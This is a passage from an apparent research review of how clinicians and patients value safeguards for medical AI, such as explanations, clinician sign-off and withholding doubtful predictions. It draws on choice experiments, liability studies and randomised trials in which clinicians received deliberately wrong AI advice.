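But the averages again combine two groups. About three quarters of respondents cared a good deal about precision and time, and their dislike of an autonomous system was too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining quarter objected strongly to autonomy, valued an in-depth explanation more than any other feature, and placed no clear value on saving time. The average of 32 minutes for a clinician's sign-off therefore describes neither group well, because most respondents would accept an autonomous system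 for little time saved, and the rest probably would not accept one however much time it saved.

### What the small samples rule out

Each of these four studies had between 66 and 114 participants. Because each person makes many choices, samples of this size can be large enough to estimate average part-worths, but they are too small for most questions about particular kinds of clinician. In the radiotherapy study, the quarter of staff who opposed autonomy were about 21 people. Only nine respondents were radiation oncologists, the doctors responsible for the treatment, while more than half were radiation therapists. The study could not have detected whether the oncologists wanted a sign-off much more than their colleagues did.

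Who chose to take part probably matters more. Hendrix and colleagues posted 350 invitations, and 22 people responded. The other 69 came through snowball recruitment, in which participants pass the survey to people they know, who may well think alike. More recent surveys have similar problems. *Primary care provider preferences regarding artificial intelligence in point-of-care cancer screening* (2025) had 99 usable responses from 733 potential respondents, or 13.5 per cent. If 60 per cent of those respondents wanted a safeguard but only 30 per cent of non-respondents did, the figure for the whole group would be about 34 per cent.

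In *ROECSG report*, a 2025 survey of American radiation oncology professionals, 85 per cent of the 80 respondents already used AI. The report attributes this high figure partly to recruiting through professional meetings and mailing lists, which attract engaged practitioners. Lewandowska and colleagues recruited in a similar way, and 54 per cent of their respondents used AI at work. Clinicians who avoid AI because they can't follow its reasoning are probably missing from both samples. To reach them, researchers could survey everyone in a few departments during working hours and report how many declined.

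### What interviews and observation add

Interviews can reveal features and levels that researchers would otherwise miss. Researchers interviewed radiologists to find the attributes for the experiment that showed the American radiologists' preference about when the AI's marks should appear. But researchers who interview only a handful of people can still miss something important. Hendrix and colleagues refined their six attributes with four primary care providers, and none of the attributes was liability. In a British survey of senior specialists that Hendrix cites, liability was one of the main concerns, along with accuracy, understandability and the quality of the evidence.

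Researchers can observe how clinicians respond when an opaque AI result contradicts them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital that used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. In all three departments, the tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement without giving reasons, which made the radiologists less certain.

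Only one of the three departments regularly took the AI's results into account in its final judgements. Its radiologists had developed ways of questioning the AI's results by working out how they related to what the radiologists had seen and knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they did not use the AI's results in their final decisions.

A questionnaire could easily miss this difference, because radiologists in all three departments could truthfully say that they worked with AI. The fieldwork also suggests that clinicians can sometimes make up for a missing explanation by investigating on their own, if they have time and can examine the evidence. The fieldwork can't prove that questioning the AI led the one department to use it, because the departments also differed in their tools and tasks. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some radiologists a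 few extra minutes and instructions for investigating each disagreement with the AI. They would need cases with known answers to also test whether those radiologists then follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

### Liability and the requirements that experiments leave out

A clinician might want an explanation because it helps her diagnose, or because it would help her defend the diagnosis in court. The choice experiments cannot distinguish these motives. Zhang and colleagues review seven papers on health professionals. Three included an attribute for explainability, but none included one for responsibility, which ranked first among the public in Denmark and Singapore. Only one paper, on Dutch trauma surgeons, included an attribute for governance, the review's category for safeguards such as regulatory approval. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence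 of how much clinicians would give up for official approval or for protection from lawsuits.

Experiments with potential jurors give some idea of the liability clinicians might face when they accept or reject AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less liable if she had accepted the advice. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce her judged liability.

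A radiologist who overrules an AI may face a greater legal risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who was sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality than if it had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI is wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. Clinicians may therefore have a legal reason to ask for published error rates, even if these don't help them with a particular patient.

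Participants in both experiments judged a short written case, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and many lawsuits never reach a jury. The experiments also don't show whether clinicians know about these risks or change their requirements because of them. Researchers could test this in a choice experiment by telling a random half of the clinicians that the hospital will cover any damages if the AI contributes to an error. If this group gave up fewer minutes for an explanation than the other half, it would show that clinicians want explanations partly for legal protection.

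Surveys that simply ask clinicians how they would like to use AI can still help identify options worth testing. In *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of 47 Swedish breast radiologists, 44.7 per cent preferred AI to replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, and 29.8 per cent preferred to keep both and add AI. Only 4.3 per cent wanted it to read mammograms alone. Radiologists who struggled to find time for screening were more positive about AI, which is consistent with the value the German radiologists placed on saving time. But the question left out approval, local testing and liability, any of which might make a radiologist more willing to give up the second reader.

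### Comparing clinicians with patients

To show that clinicians and patients require different safeguards, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions, but they rarely do. Only one of the 27 papers reviewed by Zhang and colleagues covered both professionals and the public. That study, on eye screening in China, included 39 medical staff and 318 residents but did not include explainability as an attribute.

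The 2024 skin cancer survey is more useful because dermatologists and patients chose between systems with the same features. Dermatologists ranked accuracy above explainability, and patients did the reverse. Yet the shares of each group who rejected a system that neither clinician nor patient could follow differed by only about 6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The groups may therefore disagree about how much accuracy to give up for an explanation, even if similar shares of each would refuse a complete black box.

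Other comparisons are much less safe. Lewandowska and colleagues studied both the public and professionals in radiotherapy, but only the professionals' experiment offered explanations, and only the public's included costs to the patient. The American providers chose between mammography systems that differed in how understandable they were, while the Australian women surveyed by Pearce and colleagues did not. If one group appears to care more about a doctor's oversight, the reason could be the other features included in its experiment.

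A better study would give clinicians and patients a first set of tasks with the same core attributes, such as accuracy, explanation, clinician review and responsibility, at identical levels. A second set could add minutes of their own time for clinicians and days of waiting for patients. Researchers would compare the groups only on the first set. They should also ask clinicians to choose once as the doctor and once as the patient, because a dermatologist may demand an explanation for the diagnoses she signs but not for a diagnosis of her own mole.

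## Testing when clinicians follow AI advice that is right or wrong

Australian radiotherapy staff valued an explanation at about an hour of planning time per patient, but an explanation can persuade a clinician to follow wrong advice as well as right advice. To find out which happens more, researchers have to give clinicians cases with known answers and include some AI advice that is wrong.

### How the experiments work

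In the standard design, a clinician judges each case without help, sees the AI's advice and then judges the case again. Some of the advice is wrong, and the researchers randomize whether she also sees an explanation. For example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a rash and diagnoses eczema. She then sees that the AI's diagnosis is psoriasis, and either keeps her diagnosis or changes it. If the researchers know the correct diagnosis from a biopsy, they can tell whether a change was an improvement.

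Clinicians should answer the same question before and after they see the AI's advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes a study in which doctors looked at 20 chest X-rays and first said whether they saw a collapsed lung. After seeing the AI's marks, they said whether they would order a CT scan. Their answers can show whether the AI changed their plans for a scan, but not whether it changed their diagnosis.

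Having clinicians make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's advice may affect the result, because a clinician who has just written down "eczema" may be reluctant to abandon it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but hardly helped those who had. If a hospital plans to show the AI's output alongside the photograph, this standard design may underestimate how much its clinicians will rely on the AI. Researchers can instead randomly assign clinicians to work with or without advice and compare the groups, but then they can't tell which clinicians changed their minds.

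To study how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers can use a real system's mistakes or make up the advice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports a Japanese experiment that used a real system's mistakes, with 8 cases in which the AI's list of ten diagnoses contained the right one and 8 in which it didn't. Real mistakes are more believable, but a system tends to fail on difficult cases, which clinicians might also have got wrong without it. With made-up advice, researchers can show the same case with correct advice to half of the clinicians and with wrong advice to the other half, so that any difference between the two groups is due to the advice.

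### Counting repaired and spoiled judgements

Suppose two dermatologists, Dr Ahmed and Dr Brown, each judge 100 photographs of rashes that are either psoriasis or eczema. Working alone, each gets 70 right. The AI gets 80 right. The table shows what happens after they see its advice.

| First judgement | AI advice | Cases | Dr Ahmed ends up right | Dr Brown ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
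| Wrong | Right | 22 | 17 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 84 | 72 |

Two rates describe how they use the advice:

- The repair rate is the share of wrong first judgements that a clinician corrects after seeing correct advice. It is 17 / 22 = 77 per cent for Dr Ahmed and 11 / 22 = 50 per cent for Dr Brown.
- The spoiling rate is the share of right first judgements that she abandons after seeing wrong advice. It is 3 / 12 = 25 per cent for Dr Ahmed and 9 / 12 = 75 per cent for Dr Brown.

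The spoiling rate measures over-reliance, which means following wrong AI output when one's own judgement would have been right. A low repair rate suggests the opposite problem, under-reliance.

Many studies report only how often clinicians agree with the AI. Dr Ahmed's final diagnosis matches the AI's in 58 + 17 + 3 + 8 = 86 cases, and Dr Brown's in 58 + 11 + 9 + 8 = 86, although Dr Ahmed makes far better use of the advice. Accuracy can also mislead. Dr Brown's improvement from 70 to 72 makes the AI seem slightly useful to her, but the AI also led her to misdiagnose nine patients whom she had diagnosed correctly.

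The change in accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose researchers plant errors in half of 100 cases, and Dr Brown still gets 70 per cent right alone, whatever the advice. Her first judgement would then be right in 35 of the cases with wrong advice, and wrong in 15 of the cases with correct advice. At the same two rates, she would change about 26 right judgements to wrong ones and about 8 wrong judgements to right ones, and her accuracy would fall from 70 to about 51 per cent. A hospital whose system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases shouldn't expect such a loss. Researchers should report the two rates separately, so that a hospital can combine them with its own system's error rate.

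### The trial with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is a randomised trial that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, with each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the respiratory failure, and a patient could have more than one of these conditions.

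Each clinician saw two cases without AI, followed by six with an AI model's predictions. Three of the six had predictions from a standard model, and the other three had predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased to make systematic errors. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with image-based explanations (226 people). According to The Hospitalist, a ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

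Without AI, 73.0 per cent of the clinicians' diagnoses were correct. The table shows how the predictions changed this, in percentage points.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
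| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

The biased model worsened clinicians' performance far more than the standard model improved it. Explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the reduction could easily be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that explanations did not mitigate the harm is a little too strong, because the interval includes a reduction of 7.2 points, which would be well over half of the harm. The trial does show that explanations of this kind can't be relied on to remove the harm, since clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse than without AI.

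The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison with the baseline. That order can't explain the 14-point gap between the standard and the biased model, because clinicians saw both among the same six cases.

The results also allow a rough estimate of the share of bad predictions that would cancel out the AI's benefit. If a share *b* of a hospital's cases had predictions like the biased model's and the rest had predictions like the standard model's, the average change in accuracy without explanations would be 2.9 × (1 − *b*) − 11.3 × *b*. This is zero when *b* = 2.9 / 14.2, or about 20 per cent. Above that share, clinicians would be more accurate without the AI. With explanations, the limit rises to 4.4 / 13.5, or about 33 per cent, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that explanations raise it.

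### Hiding the advice that is wrong

If explanations don't help clinicians reject wrong advice, a system could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the AI's predictions was a candidate for withholding, nearly always because it was wrong. Half of the clinicians saw these predictions. The others instead saw a message that the model "defers to you". They had to confirm beforehand that this meant they should make their own assessment.

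The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was a candidate for withholding.

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did alone. Some may have taken the message as a hint that the patient didn't have the disease. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other diseases. Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the researchers did not test whether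 this difference was more than chance.

The overall figure of 55 per cent is hard to reconcile with the error rates of 41 and 42 per cent, which imply that 58 to 59 per cent of decisions were correct. Each row comes from a separate statistical model, which may explain the gap. A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, while a hospital's software would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

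### Wrong advice from language models

The models in these trials produced scores for three diseases. A chatbot can discuss a case and give reasons, so clinicians might find its errors easier to spot or more convincing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For one group the advice was free of errors, while for the other it contained deliberate errors in three cases. The 50 participants listed in the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, had first taken a course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. According to Patel's summary in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with errors.

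Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measures the harm done by the errors, although Patel describes this as a loss caused by exposure to AI. The difference is 11.6 points averaged over six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases was about 23 points lower. Training and the freedom to ignore the chatbot therefore did not fully protect these physicians, though the trial can't show how much the training helped because it had no untrained group.

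Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro used a more lifelike setting in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an assistant built on the language model GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors named up to three diagnoses per consultation, and these included the right one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. Doctors without the assistant couldn't look anything up, so the gain over ordinary practice may be smaller. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

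The assistant also ran during the other consultations, but the doctors couldn't see its suggestions. When it was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of consultations if they could see its suggestions and 38.8 per cent if they couldn't. The difference of 17 points is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8 per cent, because much of the agreement would have happened anyway. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and with only 13 doctors in the study, the true figure could be much larger or close to zero. Other studies should also run the assistant out of sight in some consultations. Without that comparison, a researcher might have reported that doctors followed wrong advice more than half of the time.

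Clinicians can also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of their physicians access to a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these physicians scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for the others. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. A safeguard that made the physicians with access more sceptical of the model would probably not have helped them use its good advice.

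### Showing the model's reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether displaying a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer, helps. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. Each radiologist worked without AI or saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the outputs.

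| Format | Gain in accuracy over no AI (points) | GPT-4's own accuracy | Correct diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 2.5 | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. For the list, following means choosing its first diagnosis.

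Radiologists who saw the reasoning did best, 7.2 points ahead of those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with reasoning as when it came with almost none. They gained mainly by accepting more of the correct diagnoses, which is useful but doesn't protect against errors.

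They also received better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it didn't. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 could account for almost 5 of the 7.2 points. Reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the output was correct. But it had no significant effect in the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, where accuracy was 94 per cent with reasoning, 96 per cent with the list and 90 per cent with a single diagnosis. A cleaner experiment would keep the diagnosis for each case the same and vary only the text around it.

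In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that displayed reasoning encourages people to defer to a system because it looks like human thought, even though it may not match how the model reached its answer. They want developers to stop presenting it as an explanation. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and the radiologists' results support only part of it. As Lack and colleagues would expect, reasoning didn't help the radiologists reject wrong diagnoses, but it didn't make them noticeably more likely to accept them either.

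The effect of explanations may depend on the reader's expertise. Lack and colleagues describe experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations, including some written by language models, led lay people to rely too much on the AI. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. An explanation that is safe for dermatologists may therefore be risky in an app for patients.

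Wrong advice from a chatbot lowers accuracy even among physicians with training, so the main point of the older result still holds. It is less clear whether explanations protect clinicians, because the 2023 trial used image-based explanations, which differ from written reasoning, and only one of these experiments with language models compared explanation formats. The models whose real errors were tested are all fairly old. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes on such cases, but clinicians who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them.

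### Explanations that change attention or trust but not decisions

Studies that measure only trust are weak evidence about safety, because trust can rise without decisions improving. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, each of 118 participants saw one of three types of explanation. Those who saw how an image would have to differ for the AI to reach another answer reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction than the others. The participants weren't experts, and higher trust would be a bad outcome if the AI was wrong.

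Another of the eight studies measured the decisions of 35 neurosurgeons, who read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, and then with highlighted images added to explain the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The prediction evidently helped the neurosurgeons, while the highlighted images added little or nothing.

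The eye-tracking study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers, to accept or decline suggested changes to a shift plan. Six suggestions came without explanations and six with short ones, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them. Confidence was also nearly the same, at 5.69 and 5.75 on a seven-point scale, and trust did not differ significantly.

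The explanations did change where participants looked. With them, participants spent 24 per cent of their viewing time on the advice instead of 19 per cent, and 65 per cent on the shift plan instead of 73. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan. If so, they could make errors harder to catch, because managers would notice a bad suggestion by checking it against the plan. But the explanations also added text to read, which may account for some of the change, and the study didn't record whether the accepted suggestions were good. With 16 participants, it could easily have missed moderate effects on acceptance or trust. A follow-up could plant bad suggestions and test whether managers who look less at the plan accept more of them.

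The same study tested forecasts of staffing needs with and without a shaded band showing their uncertainty. Participants were less confident with the band (3.94 versus 5.00) and often misread it. Lower confidence may be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but a manager who can't tell which days' forecasts are uncertain doesn't know when to be careful.

### Whether the reviewing clinician catches errors

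Patients who want a doctor to check the AI's output presumably expect the doctor to catch its mistakes. In the experiments on wrong advice, clinicians always made the final decision, so these experiments test whether they catch such mistakes.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

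| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The figures compare ratings made with wrong advice and with correct advice, so they don't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without advice. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have made them less watchful by leading them to expect correct advice, although a good system in a hospital would create the same expectation.

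Reviewers can also overrule the AI when it is right. Suppose the rash reader makes 12,000 diagnoses a year, 600 of them wrong. A dermatologist who corrects 45 per cent of the errors prevents 270 misdiagnoses. If she also replaces 3 per cent of the 11,400 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, she adds 342, so her review makes the service slightly less accurate. To find out whether review works as a safeguard, researchers have to compare clinicians who use the AI with both the AI alone and clinicians alone.

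Spitzer and colleagues made this comparison, and GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Radiologists who saw its reasoning rejected 70 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, but also 6 to 9 per cent of its correct ones, or about 1 to 1.5 of the 16 cases it got right. Since they were still less accurate than GPT-4, they can't have replaced more than about 1.5 of its four wrong diagnoses with the right one, even though they rejected most of them. The study used short descriptions of selected cases. Review may work better in a hospital, where a radiologist can consult earlier scans or telephone the referring doctor.

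According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, and non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. A family doctor who has to approve the AI's reading of a mammogram may therefore add little protection, even if patients find her approval reassuring.

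Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret, because researchers don't plant errors there. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The specialists' notes were almost indistinguishable from those of colleagues who had no chatbot, which the researchers take as evidence that the specialists didn't just copy its assessments. But if the chatbot's assessments were similar to what specialists usually write, copied notes would also look like the colleagues' notes. To test whether the specialists caught errors, researchers would have to identify the cases in which the chatbot was wrong and check whether the specialists repeated its mistakes.

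### Measuring acceptance and safety together

Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. Radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues found all three formats about equally helpful, although those who saw the list followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as the others. The Spanish family doctors rated their assistant highly for usefulness, but those ratings don't measure whether it made them agree with wrong suggestions more often. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reports that most papers on explanations measure understanding, trust and performance. Only performance concerns clinicians' decisions, and a single figure for it combines judgements that improved with those that got worse.

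A safeguard can make each user safer and still do more harm overall, because it leads more people to use the system. Suppose half of a hospital's clinicians would use a system without explanations and nine in ten would use it with them. These shares are invented, but the effects on accuracy come from the trial with the biased model. The table shows the average change in accuracy across all clinicians, in percentage points, if those who don't use the system stay at their baseline.

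| System | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.5 × 2.9 = +1.5 | 0.9 × 4.4 = +4.0 |
| Biased model | 0.5 × −11.3 = −5.7 | 0.9 × −9.1 = −8.2 |

With the standard model, explanations more than double the benefit, mostly because more clinicians use the system. With the biased model, explanations reduce the loss per user but increase the hospital's total loss, because more clinicians use the system. Hatherley and colleagues' argument for using explanations to encourage uptake therefore depends on other evidence that the system is good.

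Researchers can measure both effects in one experiment by letting clinicians decide whether to open the AI's advice. Each clinician would first say whether she would use the system with an explanation and without one, and would then judge a series of cases with known answers. After her first judgement on each case, she could open the advice or move on. The researchers would randomize whether the advice came with an explanation and whether it was right. The share of cases in which she opens the advice is a behavioural measure of acceptance. To estimate the repair and spoiling rates fairly, the researchers should also show the advice automatically in a random subset of cases, because clinicians who choose to open it may be those least sure of themselves.

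## Checking stated preferences against what people do

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has consequences. It could distort studies of medical AI in either direction. Respondents lose nothing by asking for a dermatologist to check an app's diagnosis, so a survey may overstate how many people would wait for that check. But respondents also don't feel the fear that a real, spreading rash would cause, so the survey may instead overstate how many would accept the diagnosis unchecked.

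Zhang and colleagues report that all 27 papers in their review used hypothetical choices and that none compared those choices with real ones. These papers' estimates, such as the hour of planning time that radiotherapy staff would give up for an explanation, are therefore untested predictions. Experiments with real choices are rare. In one, Longoni and colleagues counted how many people signed up for a stress diagnosis.

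### Predicting acceptance and predicting refusal

Choice experiments have a good reputation for predicting behaviour in other areas of health. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which such experiments predicted more than 93 per cent of choices correctly, and *Location, location, location*, a British study of vaccination programmes, cites accurate predictions of choices about medical treatment and vaccination. But a high overall percentage can hide poor predictions of who will refuse. The table shows an invented example in which 1,000 people answer a choice experiment about a vaccine and later receive a real offer.

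| | Took the vaccine | Refused it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to take it | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| Predicted to refuse it | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The experiment correctly predicts 93 per cent of the 1,000 choices. It identifies 99 per cent of the people who take the vaccine but only 40 per cent of those who refuse. Predicting that everyone would take it would be right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore report the rates for takers and refusers separately, as with clinicians' repaired and spoiled judgements.

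The people who refuse black-box AI matter most, because a hospital has to keep another service for them. If a hospital planned for 5 per cent of patients to refuse an AI that assesses rashes, and 10 per cent did, it would have half the dermatology appointments it needed for them.

To predict refusal, a study must also let respondents refuse. In *The impact of health vs. non-health goals on individuals’ lifestyle program choices*, respondents had to choose between two lifestyle programmes. To estimate real demand, the researchers suggest adding the option of joining neither. The experiment by Bracic and colleagues also lacked such an option.

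The accuracy of stated preferences in predicting vaccination may also not extend to medical AI. Most people have been vaccinated and know roughly what they are choosing, but few have had to decide whether to act on a diagnosis that no doctor has seen.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and regular examinations can catch the damage early. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested an AI system that diagnoses this damage without human oversight. An operator photographs the retina, and within a minute the system reports whether disease is present or that the pictures are too poor to tell.

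The trial randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to either this examination or a referral to an eye doctor or optometrist, with an explanation of why the examination mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination. In the referral group, 18 of 82 (22 per cent) did so within six months.

The trial is good evidence that few patients refuse AI screening when they know about the AI and can still see an eye doctor. Only 6 of the 170 people invited declined to take part, and nobody assigned to the AI refused it. Participants gave written consent before the researchers assigned them to a group, so they knew about the AI. However, some were already familiar with the system from an earlier study, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

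The trial is much weaker evidence about whether patients prefer AI to a doctor. The AI examination took 5 to 10 minutes at a clinic where the patients already were, while the other group had to arrange and attend another appointment. If a technician had taken the same photographs at the same visit and sent them to a human expert, nearly everyone might have completed that examination too.

Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to what they did. In the AI group, 92.5 per cent agreed that regular eye examinations are important, though they answered after their examination, which may have raised the figure somewhat. Random assignment made the two groups similar, so most of the other group probably agreed too, yet fewer than a quarter of them had one. For their next examination, 85 per cent of the AI group said they were likely to choose AI and 57 per cent said they were likely to choose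 an eye doctor or optometrist. At least 42 per cent must have said both, so these answers can't show which one they would pick.

A retina specialist also checked all the images, because the FDA had authorised the system only for adults. If participants knew about this check, they were accepting AI with a safeguard. A consent form that mentions such a check can change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

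The system reported disease in 25 participants, of whom 16 (64 per cent) then saw an eye doctor or optometrist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22 per cent in the other group, but only the 25 had just heard that they had eye disease. The specialist's review found that the system had missed no disease and was right about 78.9 per cent of healthy eyes. These figures imply that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. Acting on a false alarm did little harm here, since it meant seeing a professional who could correct it.

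A trial in Rwanda came closer to comparing AI with human readers. According to the review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, the researchers screened 827 people and randomised the 275 whose images met the AI's criteria for referral. One group heard the AI's result immediately, while the other received advice after a human had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5 per cent went to their referral appointment, against 39.6 per cent in the second. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the groups differed in how soon they got the result as well as in who had read the image. Patients may have acted on the AI's advice because they were still in the clinic when they heard it.

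Researchers could separate the effect of who reads the image from the effect of how soon the result arrives by using four groups. Either an AI or a human would read the image, and the result would arrive either at once or three days later. Three days is a short delay for a condition that develops over years, but researchers would have to exempt anyone who needed urgent treatment from the wait.

### Opting out of AI in mammography

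Screening programmes could provide much larger samples, but the share of women who opt out of AI reading is easy to misinterpret. Suppose a programme writes to 1,000 women about AI, and 600 would sign a form agreeing to it, 20 would sign a form refusing it, and 380 would do nothing. With no change in the women's views, 98 per cent would appear to accept AI if they had to opt out, but only 60 per cent if they had to opt in.

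The 380 women who do nothing may trust the programme, or they may not have read the letter. A programme could phone a random sample of them and ask whether they knew that AI would read their mammograms. It should also report what women are offered if they opt out. Unless they can have two radiologists read their images instead, staying in the AI programme shows only that they prefer AI to no screening.

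Pearce and colleagues predicted that fewer previously screened women would attend if AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram than if it supported both. A programme could test this by randomly assigning women to an invitation for one arrangement or the other and comparing attendance. The invitation would have to explain the difference clearly, since most of their respondents had not known that two radiologists read each mammogram. Steady attendance among women who don't know about the change would not show that they accept it.

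### Automated prescriptions in Utah

Utah has suspended some of its licensing rules so that companies can test AI that prescribes medicines. The first pilot began around the start of 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions. Patients prove their identity, photograph their medicine and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The system then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists a price of $4 per renewal and 190 eligible drugs.

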